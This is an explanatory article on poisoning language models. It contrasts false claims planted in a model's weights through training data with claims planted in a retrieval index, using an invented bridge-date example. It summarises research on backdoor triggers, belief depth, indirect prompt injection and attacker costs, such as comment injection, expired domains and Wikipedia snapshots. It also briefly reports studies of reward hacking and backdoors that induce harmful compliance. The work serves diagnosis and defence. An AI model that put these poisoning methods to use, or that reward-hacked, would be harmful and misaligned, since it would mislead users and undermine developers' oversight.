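# Poisoned Weights or Poisoned Retrieval: How to Tell Which One Produced a False Answer

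## Two places a false answer can come from

Poisoning a language model means deliberately placing false or harmful text where the model will learn from it or read it. Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. An assistant may repeat a planted falsehood because training or direct editing changed the model itself, or because the assistant's search step fetched a poisoned document before answering, even though the model is intact. A user who sees only the answer cannot tell which happened, because both can produce the same answer. The two causes differ in how long the falsehood lasts, how an investigator can detect it, what resources the attacker needs, and how it can be repaired.

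Suppose a visitor asks an assistant when a town's bridge opened, and the assistant says 1931 when the correct year is 1913. To find out why, we need to know something about where a language model's answers come from.

### Training and weights

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model computes the probabilities with a large network of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between those units are called weights (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay the same from one conversation to the next.

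In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer collects a huge amount of text from across the internet and runs the model over it for weeks or months. At each position in the text, the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens), which is smaller when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true. If a training document contains the words "the bridge opened in 1931", the adjustment makes 1931 a little more probable after "the bridge opened in", regardless of who wrote the document or why.

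A planted claim can also enter during any of the later stages of training, which adjust the same weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Post-training turns the raw "base model" into an assistant by combining fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. In continued training, developers start from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights, and return to next-token prediction on more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) started from a checkpoint halfway through the original training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and continued training it on mixtures of clean and poisoned text.

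A model's context is everything it reads while producing an answer: the operator's standing instructions, the user's question, the conversation so far and any documents the system supplies. Context influences the answer without changing the model's weights. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state without a helpful document in its context. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of models that write code, defines it as the model's response to the question in isolation. The term refers only to the source of the knowledge, so a model whose weights hold the wrong year for the bridge, 1931, still has parametric knowledge of it.

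Pretraining is too slow and expensive to repeat whenever the world changes, so developers keep a released product current through continual fine-tuning and access to external databases of recent facts. Bengio and colleagues list both methods, and an attacker can exploit either one.

### Retrieval, step by step

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document collection or the web and gives the model the results along with the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls RAG the default way to adapt a model to knowledge that its weights lack.

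Before anyone asks a question, the operator gathers a collection of documents, *D*, and cuts each one into passages. A neural network called an encoder converts every passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The stored passages and their embeddings form the index.

When a question *Q* arrives, an encoder converts it as well, and the retriever scores each passage *T*ᵢ by how closely the two lists match. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, and Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, who study attacks on such systems, both write the score as

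*S*(*Q*, *T*ᵢ) = Sim(*f*_Q(*Q*), *f*_T(*T*ᵢ))

where *f*_Q and *f*_T are the encoders for questions and passages, and Sim is a measure of similarity, commonly the cosine of the angle between the two lists or their dot product. The system ranks the passages by score and keeps the *k* highest, the set *E*ₖ(*Q*; *D*). It places those passages in the model's context, and the model generates the answer:

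*A* = LLM(*Q*, *E*ₖ(*Q*; *D*))

Suppose *k* is 2 and three passages closely match the visitor's question. A planted page that gives 1931 scores 0.84, the town archive's page with 1913 scores 0.81, and a newspaper item that also has 1913 scores 0.79. The model receives only the planted page and the archive's page. The score measures only how similar a passage is to the question, so a false page can rank first even in an otherwise accurate collection.

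Many working systems add exact keyword matching to this scheme, or a second ranking pass before the final selection. The most important change for diagnosis is agentic search, in which, as Tang and colleagues describe it, the model decides at run time whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. An assistant with a search tool may therefore answer from its weights alone, so the tool's presence is little evidence that an answer was retrieved. Some systems retrieve only when the model's output indicates that it lacks the answer. In such a system, a model with 1931 firmly in its weights could skip the search that would have found 1913.

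A design called P-RAG makes the distinction between weights and retrieval less clear. It converts each document in advance into a small set of changes to the weights, then answers a question by applying the changes for whichever document the search selects. A falsehood in such a document still comes from retrieval, because it reaches the model only when the search selects that document.

### Five histories of the same sentence

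| How 1931 got into the answer | Likely answer with retrieval switched off | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker's page entered the training data | 1931 | Changing the weights |
| Someone edited a checkpoint, and the operator installed it | 1931 | Changing the weights, or returning to a clean checkpoint |
| An attacker's page entered the search index | 1913, or a guess | Deleting or blocking the page |
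| An attacker's page entered both | 1931 | Changing the weights and removing the page |
| Nobody planted anything: the model guessed, or misread an honest page | Anything | Better sources, or a model that more often admits ignorance |

The first two rows show the weight route and the third shows the retrieval route. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attackers by what they can control, and its categories fit these cases. An attacker with "training data control" can insert or modify training examples. One with "model control" can modify the weights, as anyone can when a model's weights are public. "Resource control" is control over documents and web pages that a model takes in at run time.

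An attacker may be able to poison both places with no extra effort. AI companies run crawlers, programs that collect web pages, for both training and search. OpenAI uses GPTBot to gather possible training material and OAI-SearchBot for its search features. According to its documentation, the company may use a single crawl for both purposes if a site allows both crawlers. One page with a false date could therefore enter both the training set and the search index. Anthropic also runs separate crawlers for training and search. A site owner who blocks the training crawler signals that the site's future material should be left out of training, but this doesn't affect text the crawler has already collected.

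The innocent explanation in the last row should be taken seriously, because a model can give many false answers without any attack. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, asked Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, factual questions without giving it any documents. It answered 43.4% correctly and 44.6% wrongly.

### What a planted claim is not

A planted claim is a false statement that someone placed on purpose so that a model would repeat it. Several other things produce similar answers. The most common is ordinary hallucination, in which the model generates a plausible falsehood without an attacker's involvement. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. They prove that pretraining leads to errors even when every training document is accurate. For arbitrary facts that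 follow no pattern, such as a person's birthday or the year a small town's bridge opened, a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should give false answers on at least about 20% of birthdays.

Repeating the question gives a hint, because a guess tends to change while a planted 1931 should keep coming back. But a model can also repeat the same guess. A correct document doesn't rule out hallucination either. Kalai and colleagues treat errors that contradict the prompt as a separate category, and an assistant that reads "opened in 1913, widened in 1931" could still return the wrong year.

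Retrieved documents can mislead a model even when nobody wrote them to fool it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, count misinformation and temporal conflict as separate types of disagreement between documents. The distinction helps because an old page about the town's mayor can be out of date through no fault of its author, whereas a page that gives 1931 as the year the bridge opened was wrong when it was written, though its author may have meant no harm. In May 2024 a search engine advised its users to put glue in pizza sauce, and Pham and Tran trace this and a similar answer to a joke in a forum thread and a satirical article. Both falsehoods came through retrieval.

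A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. In their main experiments, Souly and colleagues trained models to emit gibberish after a trigger and to write normally otherwise. A planted claim about the bridge needs no trigger beyond a question about the bridge. But a model might combine the two, giving 1913 to ordinary visitors and 1931 to anyone whose prompt contains the trigger. An investigator who tests that model without the trigger will find nothing wrong.

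The last related problem also comes from retrieved documents. A page can carry a claim (the bridge opened in 1931) or an instruction (text that directs the assistant to answer 1931). Attacks that use instructions are called indirect prompt injection, and they work because, as NIST explains, a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists them separately from knowledge poisoning. The difference matters for defence. Zou and colleagues point to earlier studies that detected injected instructions with few misses and few false alarms, but such a detector would miss a false date in an ordinary sentence because the sentence contains no instruction.

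### Persistence, detection, cost and repair

A false claim in the weights is present in every copy of the model and every conversation until someone changes the weights. More training on clean text may weaken it, but perhaps slowly. When Souly and colleagues kept training a model that had a backdoor, the backdoor weakened only gradually. A planted document affects answers for as long as it stays in the index and keeps ranking in the top *k*. That can be a long time, and if nobody removes the document, it can lead the model to give the same false answer to everyone who asks the question.

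Poisoning is easier to detect in retrieval than in the weights, at least in principle. An operator who logs the retrieved passages can search them for 1931. The weights have no readable entry for the bridge, and NIST warns that poisoned data in a large training corpus may be very difficult to find.

It is hard to compare how much planted text the two kinds of poisoning require, because the published attacks had different goals. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question in a database of millions and got the false answer they had chosen 90% of the time. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to poison models of up to 13 billion weights, but their attack made the models produce gibberish after a trigger. Neither figure measures how many documents it would take to put a false date into a model's weights.

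A wrong diagnosis leads to a wasted repair. Suppose the operator deletes the planted page from the index, but the model had already been pretrained on it. The weights are unchanged, so the next visitor may well get 1931 as the answer again. The opposite mistake is more expensive. An operator who blames the weights may retrain the model from scratch or from an earlier checkpoint, as NIST's account of exact unlearning requires, while the planted page stays in the index, where the new model can still retrieve it.

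Accurate weights offer little protection against that page. Pham and Tran took questions that a model answered correctly on its own and supplied a context altered to give a wrong answer. The Qwen model then answered correctly only 8.2% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller open model, 12.0%. Llama gave a wrong answer about 20% of the time and mostly declined to commit to an answer.

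## What it means for weights to hold a false belief

An assistant that answers 1931 with its search switched off has most likely produced the date from its weights, but that answer doesn't show how widely the model uses the false date. The model might give 1931 only when a visitor asks in one particular way, or it might also use 1931 to work out the bridge's age, put the date into a school worksheet and defend it when a visitor objects. Researchers call the wider pattern a belief, usually without claiming that the model has a mind. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) defines a model as believing a fact if it behaves as though it does. The difficulty is choosing which behaviour to check.

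### Comparing two answers

The simplest measure compares the probabilities of a true and a false answer to the same question. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, take a prompt *x*, a true answer *y*⁺ and a false answer *y*⁻, and compute

ΔLL = log *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log *p*(*y*⁻ | *x*)

The value is positive when the model gives the true answer the higher probability, and a negative value counts as poisoned. The log-probability of an answer with several tokens is the sum of the log-probabilities of each token given the prompt and the tokens before it.

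Suppose a model splits a year into two tokens, "19" and then "13" or "31". After "the bridge opened in", a clean model assigns probability 0.5 to "19", then 0.4 to "13" and 0.1 to "31". The true year, 1913, has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the false year, 1931, has 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. With natural logarithms, ΔLL = −1.61 − (−3.00) = 1.39, so the true year is four times as likely as the false one. Now suppose poisoned training changes the second-token probabilities to 0.1 for "13" and 0.8 for "31". Then 1913 has probability 0.05 and 1931 has 0.40. ΔLL falls to −2.08, so the false year is now eight times as likely as the true one.

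Because the prompt contains no documents, the measure reflects the weights alone, but it compares only two candidate answers. A model that gives 1913 a probability of 0.002 and 1931 a probability of 0.004 scores −0.69, the same as a model that gives them 0.3 and 0.6, even though the first model would nearly always give some other answer. Each extra token also lowers the sum, which puts longer answers at a disadvantage unless the researcher divides by the number of tokens.

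### How repetition shifts the preference

Churina and colleagues continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on passages about 52 well-established facts. Each passage stated either the fact or a plausible false version of it, such as that the tiger, rather than the cheetah, is the fastest animal. The passages imitated news, encyclopedias, forums, social media and academic writing. The poison ratio, the share of passages that gave the false version, was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0.

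At a poison ratio of 0.1, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% at 0.5 and passed 55% at 0.9 and 1.0, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100% poison, which conflicts with the 27–33% in its own results. Answers that matched neither version mostly stayed between 25% and 35%, so the false answer mainly replaced the true one.

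These ratios don't show what share of the web an attacker would need to control, because the training corpus contained only passages about the tested items. At a ratio of 0.1, one in ten of all the passages in that corpus carried a planted falsehood, whereas passages about a town's bridge would make up a tiny part of a real corpus. The experiment is better evidence about what happens when a model is trained on both true and false statements of the same fact. At 0.5 the two were equally common, and the model still favoured the true version more often, presumably because it already did so after its original pretraining.

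Preferences also changed abruptly, staying level over many checkpoints and then flipping within a short stretch of training. With fully poisoned text, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 steps. The paper equates this with roughly 100,000 tokens, though the batch settings in its appendix allow for about a million. An operator who gets the right answer from one checkpoint can't assume that the next will give it too.

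Churina and colleagues used the logit lens to see where in the network the preference changed. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which revises a set of internal numbers called activations. The logit lens converts the activations at an intermediate layer directly into scores for the next token, as if the model had stopped there. With half or more of the text poisoned, the damage appeared mainly in layers 25–36. At layer 36, the average score for the true answer minus the score for the false one was −7.3 at a poisoning ratio of 1.0, −4.5 at 0.9 and about −1.5 at 0.5, but it remained positive at 0.1. Individual items varied a good deal. One model's answer switched from zebra to okapi by layer 9, while cheetah led tiger until layer 26.

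A model's next-word prediction settles in its late layers, so a method that scores next words will tend to find changes there. Two other tests in the 3-billion-weight model also had their largest effects in late layers. One switched off single attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, and the other was activation patching, a method relevant to repair. In the smallest model, some influential heads were as early as layer 1.

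Some of these models were also partly broken, with severe drops in their scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. When asked to justify a false answer, models at early checkpoints gave coherent but false reasons, such as that helium has four protons. After more than 1,000 training steps, the false answer remained but the reasons broke down into loops and fragments. A negative ΔLL doesn't distinguish a falsehood that fits with the rest of what a model can state from one the model has only been trained to repeat.

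### Belief depth

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed a set of tests for that difference. Their term, belief depth, covers three properties:

- Generality: the model uses the claim in related tasks and reasoning, even when nobody mentions it.
- Robustness: the model keeps to the claim when someone challenges it or asks it to check its own answer.
- Representation: the model's activations treat the claim like a true statement.

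They compared three methods of planting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts per fact and kept the best. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights directly. For synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents per fact, about 20 million tokens in all, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

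One of the planted facts was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test generality, Slocum and colleagues asked for things such as a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. To test robustness, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

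| Method | Generality | Robustness | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Strong, except on egregious falsehoods | Weak: belief often collapsed | Passed a standard probe, failed a stricter one |
| AlphaEdit | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| SDF | Strong, except on egregious falsehoods | Strong, except on some egregious falsehoods | Passed a standard probe; only the most plausible claims passed the stricter one |

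For the standard probe, the researchers trained a small classifier on the activations that ordinary true and false statements produce. A planted claim passed if the classifier labelled it true and the correct version false. The stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model in which they had planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones. They trained this probe on other planted falsehoods before testing it on a new one. It detected most of the falsehoods, but missed every planted event dated after the end of the model's original training data and three of the five plausible false events dated before it.

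Less plausible claims were harder to plant. "Gravity follows an inverse cube law" was hard to plant deeply because it contradicts so much else in the training data, whereas a wrong opening year for a small bridge contradicts very little. For most facts, the false belief emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Even a notice at the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, reduced belief only in the egregious claims. Longer reasoning also did little to dislodge a claim. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, switched between the false claim and the true one in 10% of cases or fewer when it reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens.

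Slocum and colleagues held the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts had generated them. Using more prompts made little difference to answers to direct questions but greatly improved the model's use of the claim in related reasoning. This variety may help explain why two findings about language conflict. SDF models trained only on English documents gave the planted answer about as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, while Churina's poisoned models more often gave an unclear answer when asked in Russian. The models and training methods also differed, so variety is only one possible explanation.

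SDF doesn't always change a model's behaviour. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of a model's answers to direct questions but not its behaviour on downstream tasks. These are contested social issues, and a shift in attitude may affect downstream behaviour less readily than a false belief about a temperature or a date.

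### Why one direct question is a weak test

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) measured how often a false answer leads to a false decision. They trained eight models on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 false statements for each targeted country, and trained control models on true statements in the same positions. They then tested both groups with direct questions and a game called Guess the Capital.

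In the game, a simple program picks a country's capital from eight city cards. It asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. Each card has its own pattern of correct answers, and the program picks the card whose pattern is closest to the model's replies. Any two patterns differ on four of the seven questions, so one wrong reply can't change the result. The program's rule never changes and the model never sees the whole board, so a different pick can only come from different replies.

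On direct questions the poisoned models favoured the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. In the game, false choices rose by only 1.7–14.4 percentage points over truthful training. Four of the eight models show the range:

| Model | False choice, direct questions | False choice in the game, after truthful → false training | Game accuracy, after truthful → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
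| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

The program's tolerance for mistakes explains part of the gap, but the gap already appears in single replies. On one question that separated the true capital from the false one, the poisoned Qwen2.5-0.5B favoured the false side on 42.4% of boards, against 27–29% for clean models. The training text is a more likely cause. In the smaller Qwen2.5 runs, it repeated each falsehood in only five sentence patterns, which prepares a model to complete "The capital of France is" but little else. False statements also made up about 35% of the training tokens, which is a very high share.

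A correct direct answer can be just as misleading. At 500 false statements per country, Qwen2.5-0.5B still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, each a pairing of a country with a training run. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which a correct choice changed to the planted one. Two models with truthful training differed in that way on only about three boards. The damage was visible in the size of the true capital's lead in log-probability per token, which had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15. An investigator who records only "passed" would miss this.

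False training also produced wrong answers other than the planted one. Gemma-2-9B lost 26.4 points of accuracy in the game, but it chose the planted capital only 10.3 points more often. When some replies fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the program can pick a third city. Someone searching the outputs for Berlin would miss those errors.

### A story without its number

Tian and Rizoiu found a similar problem with real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had reported legal action against 183 people and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a small Qwen model (identified as Qwen3.5 in the main text but Qwen2.5-1.5B in the appendix) on the posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. The false passages made up 1.76%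 of the training tokens, a far smaller share than in the capital experiments.

They then asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Of the 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, 15 said there had been arrests for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after corrected training. Thirteen of the 15 came from prompts that never mentioned arson. The estimate is rough because each condition had only three training runs. The runs on false posts gave 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12, while no run in either control gave more than one.

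Only seven of the 15 answers repeated 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13 arrests, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the answers. A follow-up experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that described arson arrests led to arrest claims in 58.3% of answers when they gave the correct count of 24, and in 66.7% when they gave 183. Passages that gave 183 but described charges led to no arrest claims. If a planted page says the town built its bridge in 1931 to give work to the unemployed, a model may later repeat the claim about the unemployed with a different year.

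### Belief, or only a way of talking?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that a model believes anything. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that a model's internal states may represent the world, but argues that this isn't enough for belief. Someone who merely imagines that the bridge opened in 1931 represents it as having opened then, but doesn't believe it did. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A ΔLL for one question can't establish any of these, because it only compares the probabilities of two strings of words.

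*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests the objection by telling Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that honey spoils quickly. The model scored 100% on all four of the belief tests from an earlier study of SDF. It still scored at or near 100% when also told that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false. Passing these tests therefore can't show that a model isn't pretending.

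Slocum and colleagues gave a model a similar instruction to pretend but got a different result under pressure. The model did well on ordinary questions but worse when asked to scrutinize its own reasoning. SDF models mostly kept to the false claim under the same challenge. The wording of the challenge may explain why the two studies differ, since Slocum and colleagues told the model to answer according to what it actually believed. In another test, they trained a model on conversations in which a system prompt told it to pretend, and the false belief disappeared once they removed the prompt. These results suggest that SDF does something other than teach a role.

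Evidence from inside the model supports this reply. Sutradhar and Roger decoded the middle-layer activations of Qwen3-8B into words and counted terms such as "false" and "incorrect". They found few of these terms when an SDF model repeated its own planted claim, but more when the text contained a false claim from outside its training. They also found more when the original model was given a false fact in its prompt. A low count doesn't prove belief, because a model might represent falsehood in ways that those words don't capture. Successful probes are not proof of disbelief either, since Slocum and colleagues found that their stricter probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed, and their synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages did.

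A visitor who asks about the bridge is misinformed whether the model believes the 1931 date or only plays along with it. The distinction matters more to an operator who has to predict what the model will do after further training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in a test, as acceptable behaviour. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even in adversarial debate. Next they trained it on coding tasks that rewarded such exploits. It became more broadly misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents, with scores of 0.37–0.55 against 0.25–0.36. If the new belief had replaced the old association between cheating and bad behaviour, the coding training should have done little wider harm.

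The documents did influence later training when they had no older association to overcome. Jose and Stastny wrote a second set that linked reward hacking to a preference for judging actions by their consequences. The original model showed no sign of this link, but after the same coding tasks, the model trained on these documents judged actions that way far more often. A false opening year for a small bridge is probably closer to this second case, because few training documents would have given the right year. A false capital for France would have to displace an association that pretraining had reinforced many thousands of times.

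## How false claims enter weights through training data

A web page that gives 1931 as the year the bridge opened has no effect on a model's weights until someone trains the model on it. First, a crawler has to collect the page, extraction software has to keep the relevant sentence, and the text has to pass filters that discard most of what crawlers collect. Later stages of training may then undo some of the page's effect.

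### From a web page to a training set

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text gets through the stages before training. Their method, HalfLife, gives the probability that one attempt to plant text on a web page puts that text into a training set. They studied comment sections, where a stranger can add text to a page that somebody else owns. The false date might appear in a reader's comment under a newspaper article about the bridge, for example. HalfLife multiplies three probabilities:

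P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

- **Injectable:** the page has a comment section. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4% of them.
- **Captured:** the comment survives text extraction, which strips menus and other clutter from a page. The researchers replaced real comments with planted ones in saved copies of pages, and extraction kept 71.9%.
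- **Not filtered:** the page passes the filters for Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Rules about length, repetition and similar features passed 28.8% of pages. English-language filters passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left, which comes to 5.5% overall.

The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. An attacker who wants 250 planted documents in the training set would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need to post only about 6,300 comments, though many sites would require an account. In a separate count of pages with comment sections, Graf and colleagues found that about 23% accepted comments without an account.

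The filters judge whole pages, so a false comment can pass along with a good article above it. This may be why Graf and colleagues found that revising planted comments did not make them significantly more likely to survive filtering, even when a language model revised them over several rounds with feedback from the filters.

Adverts also put one party's text on another party's pages, but web crawls don't capture that text. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advert slots in Common Crawl and found no text adverts. Almost 93% of the slots were empty placeholders that a browser fills only when it loads the page. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, about three-quarters of the slots held a frame from another site, whose contents don't become part of the page's text. Another 5.6% contained text, but none of it came from an advertiser.

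Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages as cleaner prose. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote pages that had passed the filters, planted claims survived in 65.3% of them, compared with 1.2% for random gibberish and 6.7% for a trigger string. Rewriting defends much better against backdoors than against a false date, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the date. If a developer rewrote every page, the inclusion rate for claims would fall to about 0.09%, and getting 250 documents included would take about 285,000 attempts.

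All of these figures come from simulations that used one developer's filters. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, so their 3.4% includes pages where moderators or spam protection might have blocked the comment. They also note that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 (0.067% of documents). An attacker could reach 0.13% only by trying every page in the archive.

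### Expired domains and encyclopedia snapshots

An attacker who knows which sources a developer will use can target the attack more precisely. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines ten datasets of images and captions. Their publishers distribute lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. If a domain on a list expires, whoever buys it controls what later users download from it. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could often control at least 0.01% of a dataset for no more than $60 a year.

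In a private test, Carlini and colleagues replaced only 1,000 images, 0.00025% of one dataset, and caused a model to misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack in practice. The $60 price doesn't apply directly to planting a false date, because someone who buys a domain controls the images but not the captions.

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because developers train on periodic snapshots of it. Volunteers usually revert malicious edits within minutes, but if a snapshot captures a false edit before then, the edit stays in that snapshot. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the training data they considered, so they estimate that an attacker could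 alter up to 0.27% of that data. In Dolma 3, where Wikipedia is only 0.067% of documents, the same calculation gives about 0.004%, although a share of documents isn't quite the same as a share of text.

Both weaknesses are fairly easy to fix. A dataset's publisher can distribute a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does. Wikipedia could take its snapshots in random order or hold back recent edits until moderators have had time to check them. After Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, six of the ten datasets adopted the hash checks.

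### A near-constant number of documents

Earlier studies usually measured the poisoned data an attacker needs as a share of the training data. By that measure, large models looked safer because they train on more text, so an attacker would need more poisoned documents to reach the same share. Souly and colleagues tested whether the absolute number of poisoned documents matters more. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents carrying their gibberish backdoor into each training set.

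The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. Success meant a large rise in perplexity, a score that goes up as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text, and successful attacks produced rises above 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for the largest model. The result changed little even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model.

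The pattern also held for other triggered behaviours. One trigger made Pythia switch from English to German. Another made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples determined how well this attack worked, even when the researchers increased the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Souly and colleagues suggest this may be because larger models see more clean text but also learn more from each example, so the two effects roughly cancel.

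The share does matter for some kinds of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how poisoning affects a model's general quality and finds an approximate power law:

Δ(ε) ≈ *C* ε^*a*

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens, Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. *a* varies with the model's size and how long it has trained. An attacker who wants to plant one false date isn't trying to make the model worse in general, so Souly's experiments are the closer comparison, although a date differs from a trigger in an important way.

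### From a trigger to a plain false claim

It is tempting to put the two results together and conclude that 190,000 attempted comments could make a model of any size answer 1931. That argument needs several premises:

- Comments reach real training sets at about the rate that HalfLife estimates. Graf and colleagues simulated this for one set of filters.
- A short comment has as much effect as one of Souly's documents. Neither study tested this. The comments averaged 37.5 words, perhaps 50 tokens, and the documents averaged 1,680 tokens.
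- A plain false claim takes no more documents than a trigger. The available evidence suggests that it takes more.
- Accurate documents about the same subject don't increase the number needed. The evidence on this is indirect.
- The effect survives post-training. Souly and colleagues didn't test this.

The premise about accurate documents is the hardest to carry over from backdoors to false facts. An attacker can choose a backdoor trigger that appears nowhere else, so the model never learns a different response to it from clean text. But every accurate page about the bridge makes the model more likely to answer 1913. A larger corpus probably contains more accurate pages about any famous fact, so a fixed number of false pages would have less effect as the corpus grows. The number of false pages needed is more likely to stay nearly constant for a small-town bridge, which few pages mention in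 any corpus.

Accurate text in the training data weakens the effect of false text, as it did in Churina's evenly mixed training sets, but doesn't necessarily eliminate it. When Tian and Rizoiu added false statements about capitals alongside the true ones, small Qwen models began 121 of 165 answers with the false capital. Because Tian and Rizoiu had built their corpus around the targeted countries, the false statements were far more common than they would be on the web.

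Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether the effect of untriggered claims in pretraining data survives post-training. They trained five models, with 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. In one version, 0.1% of the text was invented conversations that always took the same side in each of 100 comparisons. Half of the comparisons were about products, such as HP and Epson printers, and half were about facts, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. If the poisoned text was split evenly, each comparison had about a million tokens, more than twice the total in Souly's 250 documents.

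Graf and colleagues later varied the amount. They trained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on text that favoured one company or product over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often the model gave a higher probability to statements that favoured the same side. Because the larger models trained on proportionally more text, the published results allow a rough comparison between share and absolute amount:

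| Model size | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens (approx.) | Increase in preference for the favoured side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

With about 270,000 poisoned tokens, the two models shifted by similar amounts even though the poisoned share of their training data differed by a factor of ten. The same was true at about 2.7 million tokens. This suggests that the amount of poisoned text matters more than its share for plain claims too, at least when clean text doesn't strongly contradict them. The clean text probably didn't do so here, because unpoisoned models chose each side about half the time. The experiment shows that a claim can still influence a model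 when diluted with unrelated text, but it provides little evidence about claims that accurate documents contradict.

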